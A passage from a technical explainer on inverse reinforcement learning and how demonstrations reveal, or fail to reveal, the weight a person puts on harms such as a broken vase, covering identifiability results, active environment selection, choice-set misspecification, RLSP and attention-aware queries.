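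Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that when the environment is random, only the variance that comes from the demonstrator's own choices counts as information. If a cat breaks the vase on half of all trips whatever the person does, the vase feature varies a lot, but that variation is not evidence about the person's preferences.

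### Potential shaping and what demonstrators reveal

The best-known way to change a reward without changing behaviour is potential shaping, which adds the terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the previous section. If Φ is zero wherever a trip can end, these terms add the same total to every trip from the same starting state.

For instance, suppose Φ is −3 while the vase is broken and 0 while it is intact, with no discounting. The shaping then adds −3 when the vase breaks and +3 when someone mends it. In a house where a caretaker always mends the vase before the trip ends, the two amounts cancel, so we can't tell from the demonstrations whether the person's reward includes them. In a house where nobody mends the vase, the same reward includes a penalty of 3 per broken vase.

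The ambiguity is large when nothing restricts the form of the reward. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, restate a formula for every reward that produces a given maximum entropy policy. For any choice of one number per state and time step, the formula returns a reward that fits perfectly. Their algorithms choose among these rewards by preferring ones that rarely change over time or that need few features. Such preferences are useful for interpretation, but the demonstrator's actual reward may well change more often or need more features.

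*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds a second kind of change, which applies when the reward may depend on the next state. Suppose a person carries the vase across an uneven floor and drops it on one crossing in ten. A penalty of 3 for each dropped vase and a penalty of 0.3 for each crossing reduce the expected reward by the same amount, so they lead to the same behaviour.

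Skalse and Abate prove that these two kinds of change account for all of the ambiguity when the demonstrator is noisy and follows either the maximum entropy model or the closely related Boltzmann-rational model. Every reward that fits the demonstrations therefore ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, at least in the demonstrator's environment. An optimal demonstrator reveals much less because, in every environment except a trivial one with one state and two actions, some rewards share the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

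The vase example shows why mistakes help. With the step weight known, an optimal person who always takes the 4-step route in the far room shows only that b is at most 3, so they might enjoy breaking vases. An optimal person who takes the detour in the near room shows that b is at most −1. Further trips don't narrow either range. A noisy person's rare breakages reveal how bad a breakage is, though observing them can take a long time. For a noisy person indifferent to vases, the chance of breaking none falls below 5 percent after 84 trips in the far room, but after only three in the near room.

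A learner can also combine demonstrators of different quality without a model of their noise. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that the designer knows an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses. Each limit rules out some rewards, and the learner keeps those that satisfy all the limits. Suppose a second, careless person with the same preferences always takes the 4-step route in the near room and loses at most 3 units per trip. Then −3 − (b − 2) ≤ 3, so b is at least −4. Together with the careful person's detours, this puts b between −4 and −1.

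Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards that fit, and that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to their permitted loss, in situations nobody has visited before. They also construct datasets on which a maximum entropy fit retains a fixed error even as the error bound for their own method approaches zero. But their method depends on correct limits on each demonstrator's loss. If the careless person actually loses 5 units per trip, the true vase weight is −6, which the limit of 3 wrongly excludes.

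### Why a reward can fail in another environment

On the uneven floor, the penalty for dropping the vase and the penalty for crossing are interchangeable only because the vase falls one time in ten. On a floor where it falls half the time, the drop penalty lowers the expected reward by 1.5 per crossing, while the crossing penalty still lowers it by 0.3. If the demonstrator cares about drops but the learner chooses the crossing penalty, the learner will predict the demonstrator perfectly on the old floor but carry vases across the new one far too readily.

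Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result. If the transition probabilities differ at all between two environments, rewards that fit the demonstrations from the first can be as far apart in the second as their distance measure allows. This holds even with unlimited demonstrations from a demonstrator who follows the assumed model exactly.

The theorem lets the reward be any function of the state, the action and the next state. A short feature list excludes many of the troublesome alternatives. If the only features are steps and broken vases, for example, the learner can't represent a penalty for crossing uneven floors. But the list may omit something the person cares about, and then a person who dislikes crossing uneven floors will appear to care about vases.

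Using demonstrations from several environments is a safer way to remove the ambiguity. According to Villin and colleagues, earlier work showed that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can identify the reward up to a constant. The person's behaviour on both floors distinguishes the penalty from the charge, just as two detours of different lengths separated the vase weight from the step weight. Very similar environments help little, because they share nearly all their invisible directions.

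### Errors in the assumed model of the demonstrator

All of these results assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator's behaviour depends on the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask what happens when that assumption is slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that:

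- An arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can produce a reward error close to 1, for any behavioural model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward.
- An arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can produce an error of at least 0.5, which means that the two rewards are almost unrelated.
- An error in the assumed amount of noise does no such damage, because it only rescales the reward.

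The second result follows from potential shaping. A change to the reward that cancels with a discount factor of 0.95 leaves a remainder with 0.96, and this remainder can be arbitrarily large because Φ has no size limit.

These theorems are too pessimistic for feature-based rewards, because a short list of features with bounded weights rules out most of the extreme cases. Skalse and Abate mention restricting the rewards as a possible remedy, but point out that the restricted set must still contain the true reward. Villin and colleagues obtain a less pessimistic result by assuming that some reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every available environment. A policy that optimises the learned reward then does about as well as the demonstrator, apart from the usual estimation error.

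Even with two features, the weight fitted in the far room is very sensitive to such errors. Suppose the person has a vase weight of −3 but is sometimes absent-minded, which adds 3 percentage points to the share of trips that break the vase. With unlimited trips, the fitted weight is −0.10 in the far room and −2.72 in the near room. A small error in predicted behaviour causes a large error in the weight when the behaviour carries little information about it.

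Misjudging how consistent the person is leaves the ratio between the weights unchanged only if the learner fits all the weights together. If the person is twice as consistent as the model assumes, the near room gives weights of −1 per step and −6 per vase, so breaking a vase is still as bad as taking six steps. If the learner instead holds the step weight at −0.5, it gets a vase weight of −4.89, which makes breaking a vase as bad as taking almost ten steps.

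### Choosing the next environment

Villin and colleagues developed a method that lets the learner choose where to observe the demonstrator. The learner has a finite set of environments that share one linear reward but differ in their dynamics. In each round, it picks an environment and observes m trajectories there. It aims to minimise its worst loss across the set, where the loss in each environment is the value it gives up by planning with the learned reward instead of the true one.

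After k rounds, let H_k be the information collected so far and H_P the information that one more round in P would add. The method scores each environment by its information gain,

g_k(P) = max over v of (vᵀH_P v) / (vᵀH_k v)

where v ranges over the directions that at least one environment reveals. The gain is large when P reveals a combination of weights about which the learner knows little. Villin and colleagues prove that, once the learner has a reliable first estimate, its loss in P is at most g_k(P) times a factor that is the same for every environment. The environment with the highest gain is thus both the most informative and the one with the weakest guarantee, so the learner goes there next.

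The information depends on the unknown weights, so the method starts by cycling through all the environments. After this warm-up, the upper bound on the loss is proportional to d/(nm), ignoring logarithmic factors and a term for sampling noise, where n is the number of rounds and d is the number of independent directions that the set of environments can reveal. If the method kept cycling instead, the bound would have the number of environments in place of d. With 100 rooms and two weights, the factor would be 100 instead of 2.

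For an environment outside the set, the bound has a second term, which accounts for directions that matter there but aren't revealed by any available environment. More demonstrations can't reduce this term. For example, if the vase stands on the rug in every available room, no choice among those rooms can show what the person would do about a vase on a bare floor.

In the main experiments, simulated experts gave 100 demonstrations in sets of ten small random environments. Villin and colleagues tested the learned rewards in 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly varied" sets, rewards transferred about equally badly between all pairs of environments. In the "unevenly varied" sets, some pairs were much more alike than others.

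| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the set | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Active choice helped most when the environments varied unevenly, and hardly at all when cycling through them already gave good coverage. The last two rows show that when both methods learned from a single environment, copying behaviour worked better than IRL in new ones. This is evidence against the usual argument for IRL, that rewards transfer better than copied behaviour.

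Villin and colleagues also used sets of 100 mazes with three goals. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to match cycling with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert moved at random there, which showed that no reachable square was better than another. An environment can therefore be informative even if the demonstrator can't complete the task in it.

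The warm-up that the proofs require made the results worse. Spending a third of the budget on it raised the loss by about 15 percent on the unevenly varied sets. Choosing every environment in advance stayed competitive on the random environments but did worse than cycling in the mazes. Refitting the weights between recordings therefore seems worthwhile when the designer can do it.

This is good evidence that the choice of environments matters, although the experts were simulated and followed the assumed model exactly. The features were also simpler than a designer's harm features, with one for each state-action pair. A worst-case loss can reveal that a harm's weight is badly wrong, but only if the test includes an environment where the agent could earn more reward from other features by causing that harm.

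### Planning over every reward that fits

When the designer can't collect more demonstrations, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose that the learner keep every reward that fits the demonstrations and choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss over that set. They call this loss the uninformativeness of the data for the intended use. If it is too large, the learner needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

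Suppose the designer is sure that b lies between −10 and 0, and an optimal person has demonstrated only in the far room, which excludes none of these weights. In the near room, the 4-step route could lose up to 9 units compared with the best route (if b is −10), and the detour at most 1 (if b is 0). The detour is therefore the robust choice of a single route, with an uninformativeness of 1. Detours demonstrated in the near room would exclude every weight above −1 and reduce the uninformativeness to 0.

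If the robot may choose at random, under the same rule it takes the 4-step route one time in ten, which lowers the worst expected loss to 0.9. The rule measures two wasted steps and a broken vase in the same units, so the robot accepts some risk of breaking the vase to waste fewer steps on average. A designer who finds that risk unacceptable can restrict the robot to fixed routes or set a limit on breakages.

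Lazzati and Metelli describe planning in a new environment as one use of a reward, but their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower task of estimating how much better one given policy is than another. Their measure is still useful for choosing demonstrations because it depends on how the robot will use the reward.

### Placing harms where they tempt the demonstrator

A demonstration is informative about a harm when the demonstrator could gain something by causing it. The table covers rooms with two routes, where the shorter one breaks the vase, and a person with the usual weights of −0.5 and −3. It shows how many trips are needed to collect 2.5 units of information about the vase weight, which gives a standard error of about 0.63 if the step weight is known.

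| Extra steps to avoid the vase | Trips that break the vase | Trips needed | Vases broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 55 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 12% | 24 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 88% | 24 | 21 |

The far room would need nearly 1,400 trips. Information per trip is highest when the person breaks the vase half the time, but mild temptation gives more information per broken vase. Two extra steps seem a good compromise when vases are expensive. A designer can apply this as follows:

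1. For each harm, estimate how much the robot could gain by causing it in the places where it will work. Plan demonstrations that offer gains of that size.
2. Before recording anyone, calculate the covariance of the features in each candidate layout, both at a weight of zero and at a plausible penalty. Reject layouts in which the harm hardly varies. Directions with almost no variance show which combinations of weights would remain unknown.
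3. Separate features that usually occur together. Record trips with the vase on a bare floor, with the rug alone, and with neither, so that the step weight doesn't absorb the vase weight.
4. Vary the length of the detour, starting with short ones. This brackets the penalty even if the person makes few mistakes, since they will start to accept the breakage once the detour costs more than the vase is worth.
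5. Use cheap vases, a simulator, or a setup that stops the trip before impact. Check that people behave as they would with the real object, because someone who knows that a vase is worthless may walk straight through it. For injuries to people, set a constraint by hand instead of tempting anyone.
6. Refit after each batch, and choose the next layout by its information gain. If the first estimates are poor, cycle through the layouts once before relying on them.
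7. Stop when the remaining uncertainty no longer changes what the robot would do. In the near room the robot takes the detour for any vase weight below −1, and nine avoided breakages in ten put the estimate about two standard errors below that. A robot that will face ten-step detours needs more trips, with longer detours among them.

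## Interpreting a zero weight on a harm

The fitted weight on broken vases may be exactly zero, or so close to zero that the robot will break a vase to save two steps. A zero has at least six possible explanations besides the natural one, that the person doesn't mind broken vases. In each of them, the person may mind a great deal.

### How much ten unbroken vases prove

A likelihood ratio compares two explanations by dividing the probability of the data under one by its probability under the other. Suppose the designer wants to know whether the person has a vase weight of −3 or is indifferent, and already knows that the step weight is −0.5. In the far room, someone with a weight of −3 breaks the vase on 0.18 percent of trips, and someone indifferent breaks it on 3.5 percent. For ten trips without a breakage, the ratio is

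(0.9982 / 0.9649)¹⁰ ≈ 1.4

A designer who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely should now be 58 percent sure that the person cares.

In the near room the breakage rates are 10.7 percent and 70.5 percent. If the person avoids the vase on nine trips and breaks it on one, the ratio is

(0.1065 / 0.7054) × (0.8935 / 0.2946)⁹ ≈ 3,300

The one breakage divides the ratio by 6.6, but each avoidance multiplies it by 3. The far room would need about 240 trips without a breakage to provide equally strong evidence.

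The near room can also provide strong evidence of indifference, with a ratio of about 20,000 to 1 in its favor if the person breaks the vase on seven trips out of ten. With the unit Gaussian prior, the fitted weight is then −0.02, compared with −0.27 after ten unbroken vases in the far room. Either weight makes the robot walk through the vase in the near room, but only the −0.02 justifies letting it. The posterior standard deviation gives a hint of this difference. It falls from the prior's 1 to about 0.57 after the near-room trips but only to about 0.89 after the far-room trips, which gave the learner almost no information.

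### Telling the causes apart

A designer can use two numbers to distinguish many of the possible causes of a zero weight. To get them, the designer fixes the weight on the harm at zero, refits the other weights, and predicts how often the harm would have happened. The first number is the gap between the observed and predicted counts, which measures how much more the person avoided the harm than an indifferent person would have. The second is the variance of the predicted count, which is the information discussed in the previous section and measures how well the demonstrations could have revealed any avoidance.

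When the step weight is known, ten unbroken vases in the far room give a gap of −0.35 with a variance of 0.34. In the near room, avoiding the vase nine times out of ten gives a gap of −6.1 with a variance of 2.1. Breaking it seven times out of ten gives a gap of −0.05 with the same variance. This last result is consistent with real indifference, because there is almost no gap in a room where one could easily have appeared.

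| Cause of the zero | What the demonstrations look like | What would tell it apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person doesn't mind the harm | They cause it about as often as a zero weight predicts, even when avoiding it is cheap | They go on causing it after someone points it out |
| The harm was never tempting | It never happens, but an indifferent person would hardly ever have caused it either | Small variance; in a room where the harm saves steps, the person avoids it |
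| The harm was absent or constant | Its count is the same on every available trajectory | Variance of exactly zero, whatever the weights |
| The person wasn't attending to it | The same as for indifference | The harm becomes rarer after someone points it out |
| Another feature absorbed its effect | The person avoids the harm, and a feature that accompanies it has a large weight | Without the other feature, the weight on the harm jumps |
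| Regularisation removed it | The harm happens less often than a zero weight predicts | Large gap; the weight moves when the designer weakens the regularisation |
| The learner was wrong about the person's options | The person causes a harm that seems cheap to avoid, or avoids one that seems impossible | The weight changes when the designer corrects the list of options |

A zero weight can have several causes at once. In the far room, L1 regularisation set the vase weight to exactly zero, but only because the demonstrator had little to gain by breaking the vase. Weakening the regularisation therefore cannot by itself separate these causes. If the Gaussian prior's standard deviation doubles to 2, the far-room weight moves from −0.27 to −0.71, although the demonstrations are as uninformative as before. After seven breakages in the near room, the same change leaves the weight at about −0.02.

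The test for absorption can also be inconclusive. If the vase always stands on the rug, a large weight on the rug closes the gap completely, and the vase feature seems to explain nothing. Refitting without the rug feature shows that one of the two features matters, but not which.

Inattention is the cause of a zero weight that is hardest to tell apart from indifference. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own attention level, and when that level is near zero, any weight on the feature fits the demonstrations equally well. More demonstrations given with the same inattention don't help identify the weight. Somebody has to draw the person's attention to the vase, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses signs of neglected features to choose what to ask about.

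### People who care a little

Economists have long faced a version of this problem in choice surveys, where respondents pick between alternatives described by attributes such as cost, and some seem to ignore an attribute. A popular model sorts respondents into classes. The coefficient on an attribute is zero in some classes and has a single estimated value in the others. Researchers then read the share of respondents in the zero classes as the share who ignored the attribute. One such analysis implied that 90 percent of respondents ignored cost.

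Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argue that the zero classes also collect people who care only slightly, because the model has no other class that fits them. In the near room, for example, someone with a vase weight of −0.5 breaks the vase on about 59 percent of trips. If they break it on six of ten trips, a learner that allows only the weights 0 and −3 favors 0 by about 1,000 to 1.

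Hess and colleagues tested this on three datasets. They first estimated both values instead of fixing one at zero. The fit improved each time, and for most attributes both values differed from zero. They then kept a zero class but let the coefficient vary continuously among everyone else. This also improved the fit, and the share of people who apparently ignored an attribute fell substantially, in some cases to zero. They acknowledge that estimating both values has the opposite weakness, since the low-sensitivity class may include some people who really don't care about the attribute.

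Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013), in *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, asked respondents why they had ignored attributes. They similarly concluded from the answers that it is inappropriate to assign zero effect to every ignored attribute.

Even a small negative weight on a harm can change what a robot does. If two routes to the door are equally long and one breaks a vase, a weight of −0.5 on breaking it makes the robot take the other route, while with a weight of zero it could take either. A designer who pools demonstrations from many people should therefore be reluctant to use a model whose only low setting for the weight is zero.

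### Mistakes about what the person could have done

IRL compares what someone did with what they could have done instead, and the learner usually has to guess the alternatives. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper packet concludes that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

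The same mistake can also make a learner underestimate a harm. Suppose a screen in the near room conceals the 6-step route, so the person knows only the routes of 4 and 10 steps. Both are worth −5 under the person's true weights, so they break the vase on half their trips. A learner that assumes they knew all three routes fits a vase weight of −0.87, just short of the −1 needed to make the robot take the detour. The trips that avoid the vase would reveal the error, because the person always takes the 10-step route on them, while the fitted model gives the 6-step route a probability of 88 percent.

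A demonstrator who knows only the 4-step route breaks the vase on every trip. After ten trips, inference with a unit Gaussian prior gives breaking the vase a weight of +1.16, as if the demonstrator preferred to break it.

The learner can also assume too few options. Suppose its map wrongly marks the 4-step route as closed. No route on the map then breaks the vase, so the feature is constant, and ten deliberate detours leave its weight at exactly zero. If the route is closed but the map marks it as open, the learner treats ten forced detours as evidence of concern for the vase and gives the feature a weight of −2.16.

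Freedman and colleagues studied such mismatches in four 20-by-20 gridworlds containing lava. They drew random pairs of option sets, 24 pairs for each kind of mismatch. A simulated person chose the best option in their own set, and the robot interpreted the choice using the other set. Regret is the true reward that the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's actual options:

| Options the robot assumed | Was the best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
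| --- | --- | --- |
| Only some of the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| A partly overlapping set | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's and others | No | 0.23 |
| A partly overlapping set | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mismatches didn't make the robot's behaviour worse. The mean in the last row comes from a few very large regrets, up to 24.7. These occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the set the robot assumes they chose from, which leads the robot to update towards the opposite of the truth. In one example, the person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava, and the robot inferred that they wanted as much lava and as long a route as possible.

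The 0.04 and −0.04 are equal and opposite because, when the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain. If each pair is as likely as its swapped version, the expected regret is zero.

Freedman and colleagues also tried a more realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that end at the goal. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoids the lava and ends elsewhere. The best route the person considered was long and crossed lava, and the robot drew badly wrong conclusions from it, with a regret of 0.67.

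Their tentative advice is to assume a large set of options, since this makes the disastrous mismatch less likely. *I Know What You Meant* recommends the opposite, and proves that underestimating what the person could have done has a better worst case than overestimating it. The vase example suggests that, for harms, which options are in the set matters more than how many there are. Assuming a harmless option the person didn't have, or overlooking a harmful one they did have, makes them look careless. Assuming a harmful option they didn't have makes them look more careful than they are, which usually makes the robot waste only a few steps. A cautious designer would therefore include any plausible way the person could have caused the harm, but include a way of avoiding it only when confident the person had that option.

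People also act on beliefs and plans that the learner doesn't observe. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on IRL with a wrong model of the demonstrator, describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes they knew this may infer that they wanted a walk. Similarly, a person who breaks a vase in a dark room may not have known it was there.

In another simulation, a procrastinator has nine days to finish a tedious task and waits until the last. After six days, a learner that assumes noisy but otherwise rational choices is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she finishes it, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A learner that allows for procrastination never becomes confident that she doesn't care. The first learner's near-zero estimate had plenty of data behind it, so a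 designer can't rely on the width of the posterior to reveal that the model of the person is wrong. *Misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* argues that no behavioural model will be free of such error, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### Learning from the state of a room

Several of these causes appear in tests of Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), the 2019 algorithm that broke the far-away vase in the opening section. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) explain the idea behind it in terms of effort. Keeping a vase intact in a busy room takes effort, so an intact vase is evidence that someone wanted it intact, but dust gathers on a vase without anyone's help and so isn't evidence of any particular preference.

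If Alice, the person in the room, acted for T steps before the robot saw the state s₀, the probability of that state is a sum over her possible trajectories:

p(s₀ | w) = Σ p(ξ | w), over all trajectories ξ that end in s₀

RLSP looks for the weights w that make s₀ most probable, usually with a Gaussian prior. The gradient has a convenient form:

∇ log p(s₀ | w) = Σ p(ξ | s₀, w) ∇ log p(ξ | w)

Each term on the right is the ordinary IRL gradient for one possible past, weighted by that past's probability given the present state. Dynamic programming computes the sum without listing every trajectory. The method needs hand-written features, a state space small enough to enumerate, and a correct model of how the world changes. Without that model, the robot couldn't distinguish changes Alice caused from changes the environment caused.

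The inferred reward isn't enough to run a robot. It will probably rate s₀ as the best possible state, since it rests on the assumption that Alice was already getting what she wanted. Shah calls this a status quo bias in the 2020 dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. Shah and colleagues therefore add the inferred reward to λ times the designer's specified reward, and tune λ.

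They compared RLSP with three other robots. One followed the specified reward alone. Another also paid a penalty for any change in the features of s₀. The last used relative reachability, the penalty for lost options described earlier, with inaction as its baseline. There were five small gridworlds, one of them with two versions of the task:

- **Room with vase.** The robot has to reach a purple door, and a vase stands in the way.
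- **Toy train.** This adds a train that runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it.
- **Apples.** The specified reward is zero. The basket holds two apples, and Alice started with none.
- **Batteries.** The train stops after ten steps without a new battery. Alice started with two batteries and one is left. In the easy version the specified reward covers both the running train and the purple door, and in the hard version it covers only the door.
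- **Far-away vase.** The vase stands on the robot's route but far from any route Alice would sensibly take.

| Task | Specified reward alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
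| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the toy train room, the robot penalized for any change immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. RLSP put zero weight on the train's position, even though it changed constantly, because the changes could be explained without Alice's preferences. Only RLSP picked apples or kept the train running in the hard version, since the two penalties treat using up a battery as damage.

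These are proofs of concept, in rooms that Shah and colleagues designed to demonstrate the method's properties. They are good evidence that a single state can contain usable information about what people want left alone, but much weaker evidence that a robot could extract that information from a real house.

### The far-away vase

RLSP's weight in the last room is near zero because Alice could have broken the vase only by making a long, pointless trip, which is also why the weight in the far room is small. A correct model of how vases break didn't help. Both penalties protected the vase because neither depends on what Alice did.

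RLSP also produced near-zero weights that were right. When Shah and colleagues ran it without Alice's starting position in the room with the vase, it gave carpets a weight close to zero, and Alice was in fact indifferent to carpets. The best-fitting weights alone don't show whether a near-zero weight is right. Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that samples from the whole posterior, and suggested using it to find features the robot is uncertain about. They didn't pursue it, because in early tests it was slower and noisier than the gradient method, and they averaged its samples anyway.

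### Why not knowing where Alice started helped

The robot avoided the far-away vase once RLSP allowed for starting positions from which Alice's shortest path went through it.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate in the vase example. Suppose the learner sees an intact vase after a single trip, and compares a vase weight of −3 with indifference. If it knows that the trip took place in the near room, the likelihood ratio is 3.0. If it knows that the trip took place in the far room, the ratio is 1.03. If it thinks the two rooms equally likely, it has to average the probabilities of an intact vase:

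(0.998 + 0.893) / (0.965 + 0.295) ≈ 1.5

Uncertainty about the start thus strengthens the apparent evidence when the person was in fact far from the vase, and weakens it when they were near. RLSP's vase weight shifted in the same directions. When the start was unknown, it became less negative in the ordinary room and negative enough to protect the vase in the other.

Shah and colleagues say that uncertainty about the start prevents the algorithm from overfitting to the few trajectories consistent with a known start. That fits the ordinary room, where a known start had given carpets a spurious positive weight, but it doesn't seem to fit the far-away vase. If Alice started far away, her trip was almost no evidence about vases. Had she been indifferent to them, she would still have left the vase intact, and the robot would have reached the same conclusion. The robot did the right thing because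 Alice happened to care. A designer who knows the starting position and wants a more cautious robot would do better to put the caution into the prior on the vase weight than to pretend the position is unknown.

### The assumed length of Alice's past

RLSP also needs a value for T, the number of steps Alice acted for. Shah and colleagues tested different values of T. They left the starting position unknown, because a wrong T is often inconsistent with a known start. The robot did worse when T was too small. One or two actions could have served many purposes, so the robot can infer little about Alice's reward from them.

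When T was too large, the robot still learned what to leave alone, because a vase that survives longer is stronger evidence that someone was avoiding it. Overestimating T exaggerates this evidence, but the error happens to make the robot more cautious. In the far-room example, if the person made ten trips but the learner assumes 100, an intact vase appears to favour a weight of −3 by 30 to 1, when the true ratio is 1.4 to 1.

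For things that Alice actively did, a large T has the opposite effect. If she picked only two apples in 100 steps, she can't have wanted apples much, so RLSP performed worse in the apple room. In the battery room, the only remaining explanation was that she had waited until the 98th step to put the battery in, and hardly any reward function fits that behavior. Even so, the robot with a badly wrong T did about as well as one that followed the specified reward alone.

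### Batteries and trains

In the battery room, one feature absorbs another's effect. Alice used up a battery and the train kept running. She may have wanted the train to run, or she may have wanted fewer batteries, and it is nearly impossible to tell which from the final state. RLSP gave weight to both preferences, and in this room either one makes the robot deliver the remaining battery. In a house with spare batteries and no train, the same weights would give the robot a reason to get rid of the spares.

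With an unknown start, RLSP got the weight on the harm feature itself wrong. The layout implied that Alice had inserted the battery two steps before the robot arrived. If the train had started with very little charge, she must therefore have let it stop when she could have prevented it. After averaging over such pasts, RLSP gave the train's loss of charge a weight just above zero, although the true reward favours a running train. The robot still delivered the battery, presumably because of the negative weight on batteries, so its success in this room did not reveal the error.

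### Learned features

By 2021, a later version of RLSP did not need hand-written features or a list of every state. It uses a neural network to learn features, and learned inverse models to infer which actions probably led to a state. It reproduced a specific skill in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, from a single state sampled from a skilled policy.

That is progress towards realistic environments, but for learning tasks, not for avoiding harms. A skill leaves traces in the state, such as the position and speed of a running body, whereas an avoided harm may leave none. An encoder trained without examples of broken vases may not represent them, in which case the designer doesn't get even the near-zero weight that might have prompted a closer look.

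### Preferences that nobody had to act on

RLSP attributes the state of the world to human effort, so it can't detect a preference that is satisfied without it. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen. People very much want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but they didn't put it there, and it remains in spite of what they do.

The far-away vase is a smaller example of the same problem, since it also survived without anyone's help. But the designer could move the vase into Alice's path and watch her again. Nobody can run that experiment with the atmosphere, so a weight on oxygen would have to come from what people say or what the designer already knows. Shah and colleagues think this problem has limited relevance to household robots but may become important for more capable systems.

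## Asking the demonstrator about a doubtful weight

When a low weight could mean either that the demonstrator didn't notice the vase or that they didn't care about it, the designer can point the vase out and ask. Demonstrations still help, because they can suggest which features to ask about.

### A separate attention level for each feature

In the version of the maximum entropy model used by Merker and colleagues, each feature's attention level β_i multiplies its weight:

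P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + β_k w_k φ_k(ξ))

Behaviour depends on the attention level β_i and the weight w_i only through their product. In the near room, a person with a vase weight of −3 and an attention level of 0.5 breaks the vase on 35 percent of trips, the same rate as a fully attentive person with a weight of −1.5. If β_i is zero, the feature drops out of the formula, so the posterior for its weight equals the prior. A learner that assumes full attention would instead fit a weight of zero to someone who breaks the vase on 71 percent of trips.

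Low attention also makes demonstrations less informative. The first derivative of the log-probability with respect to w_i is the usual observed-minus-expected count multiplied by β_i, and the second derivative has a magnitude equal to the feature's variance multiplied by β_i². If the variance stays the same, a person who gives the vase a tenth of their full attention must make a hundred times as many trips to provide the same information.

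Multiplying the weight is a simplification, because a person who overlooks something may also be wrong about what will happen. A driver who overlooks ice doesn't expect to slip on it. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated such a driver, who plans with a picture of the road that omits some objects. They then fitted IRL to 100 of the driver's trajectories, with adjustable noise and discount factor and a possible bonus for driving on ice. The fitted policy was noisier than the driver and largely avoided one of two ice patches that the driver crossed about equally often. No reward in that family reproduced the behaviour, even though the learner already knew the rest of the true reward. For the vase, multiplying the weight is adequate, since overlooking a vase doesn't change where a route leads.

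### Finding the features to ask about

Merker and colleagues look for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. Someone who is careful about a laptop will carry a cup past it at a similar distance each time, so widely varying distances suggest that the person isn't thinking about the laptop.

Some features naturally vary more than others, so the algorithm needs a standard of comparison. Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrators who attend to every possible subset of the features and ignore the rest. This gives two reference distributions for each feature, one for its variance when demonstrators attend to it and one for its variance when they don't. Both are in the feature's own units, so rescaling a feature doesn't affect the comparison. For a candidate set U of neglected features, the algorithm computes

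P(U | variances) ∝ P(U) · Π P(σᵢ² | feature i ignored if it is in U, attended to otherwise)

where σᵢ² is the observed variance of feature i, and picks the most probable set.

This is a sensible test for distances, but it can easily miss a rare harm. After ten far-room trips without a breakage, the variance of the vase feature is zero. An attentive person with a weight of −3 is only 1.4 times as likely to produce that result as someone who ignores the vase. But if both explanations start out equally likely, this difference is enough for the algorithm to classify the person as attentive, so it doesn't query them about the vase.

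The variance also doesn't show whether the person usually broke the vase or usually avoided it. Seven breakages in ten near-room trips give a sample variance of 0.23, the same as three in ten. The variance therefore favours inattention over attention by only about 4 to 1, while the count favours it by 20,000 to 1. A designer who uses this test for side effects should also compare the counts and ask about any harm that would hardly have varied even if the person had ignored it.

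### New demonstrations after an explanation

Once the algorithm has picked the neglected features, the robot names them and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them. For example, it might say that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop. The learner then fits one set of weights to all the demonstrations, giving the named features a low attention level in the original batch and a high one in the new batch, and the other features the reverse.

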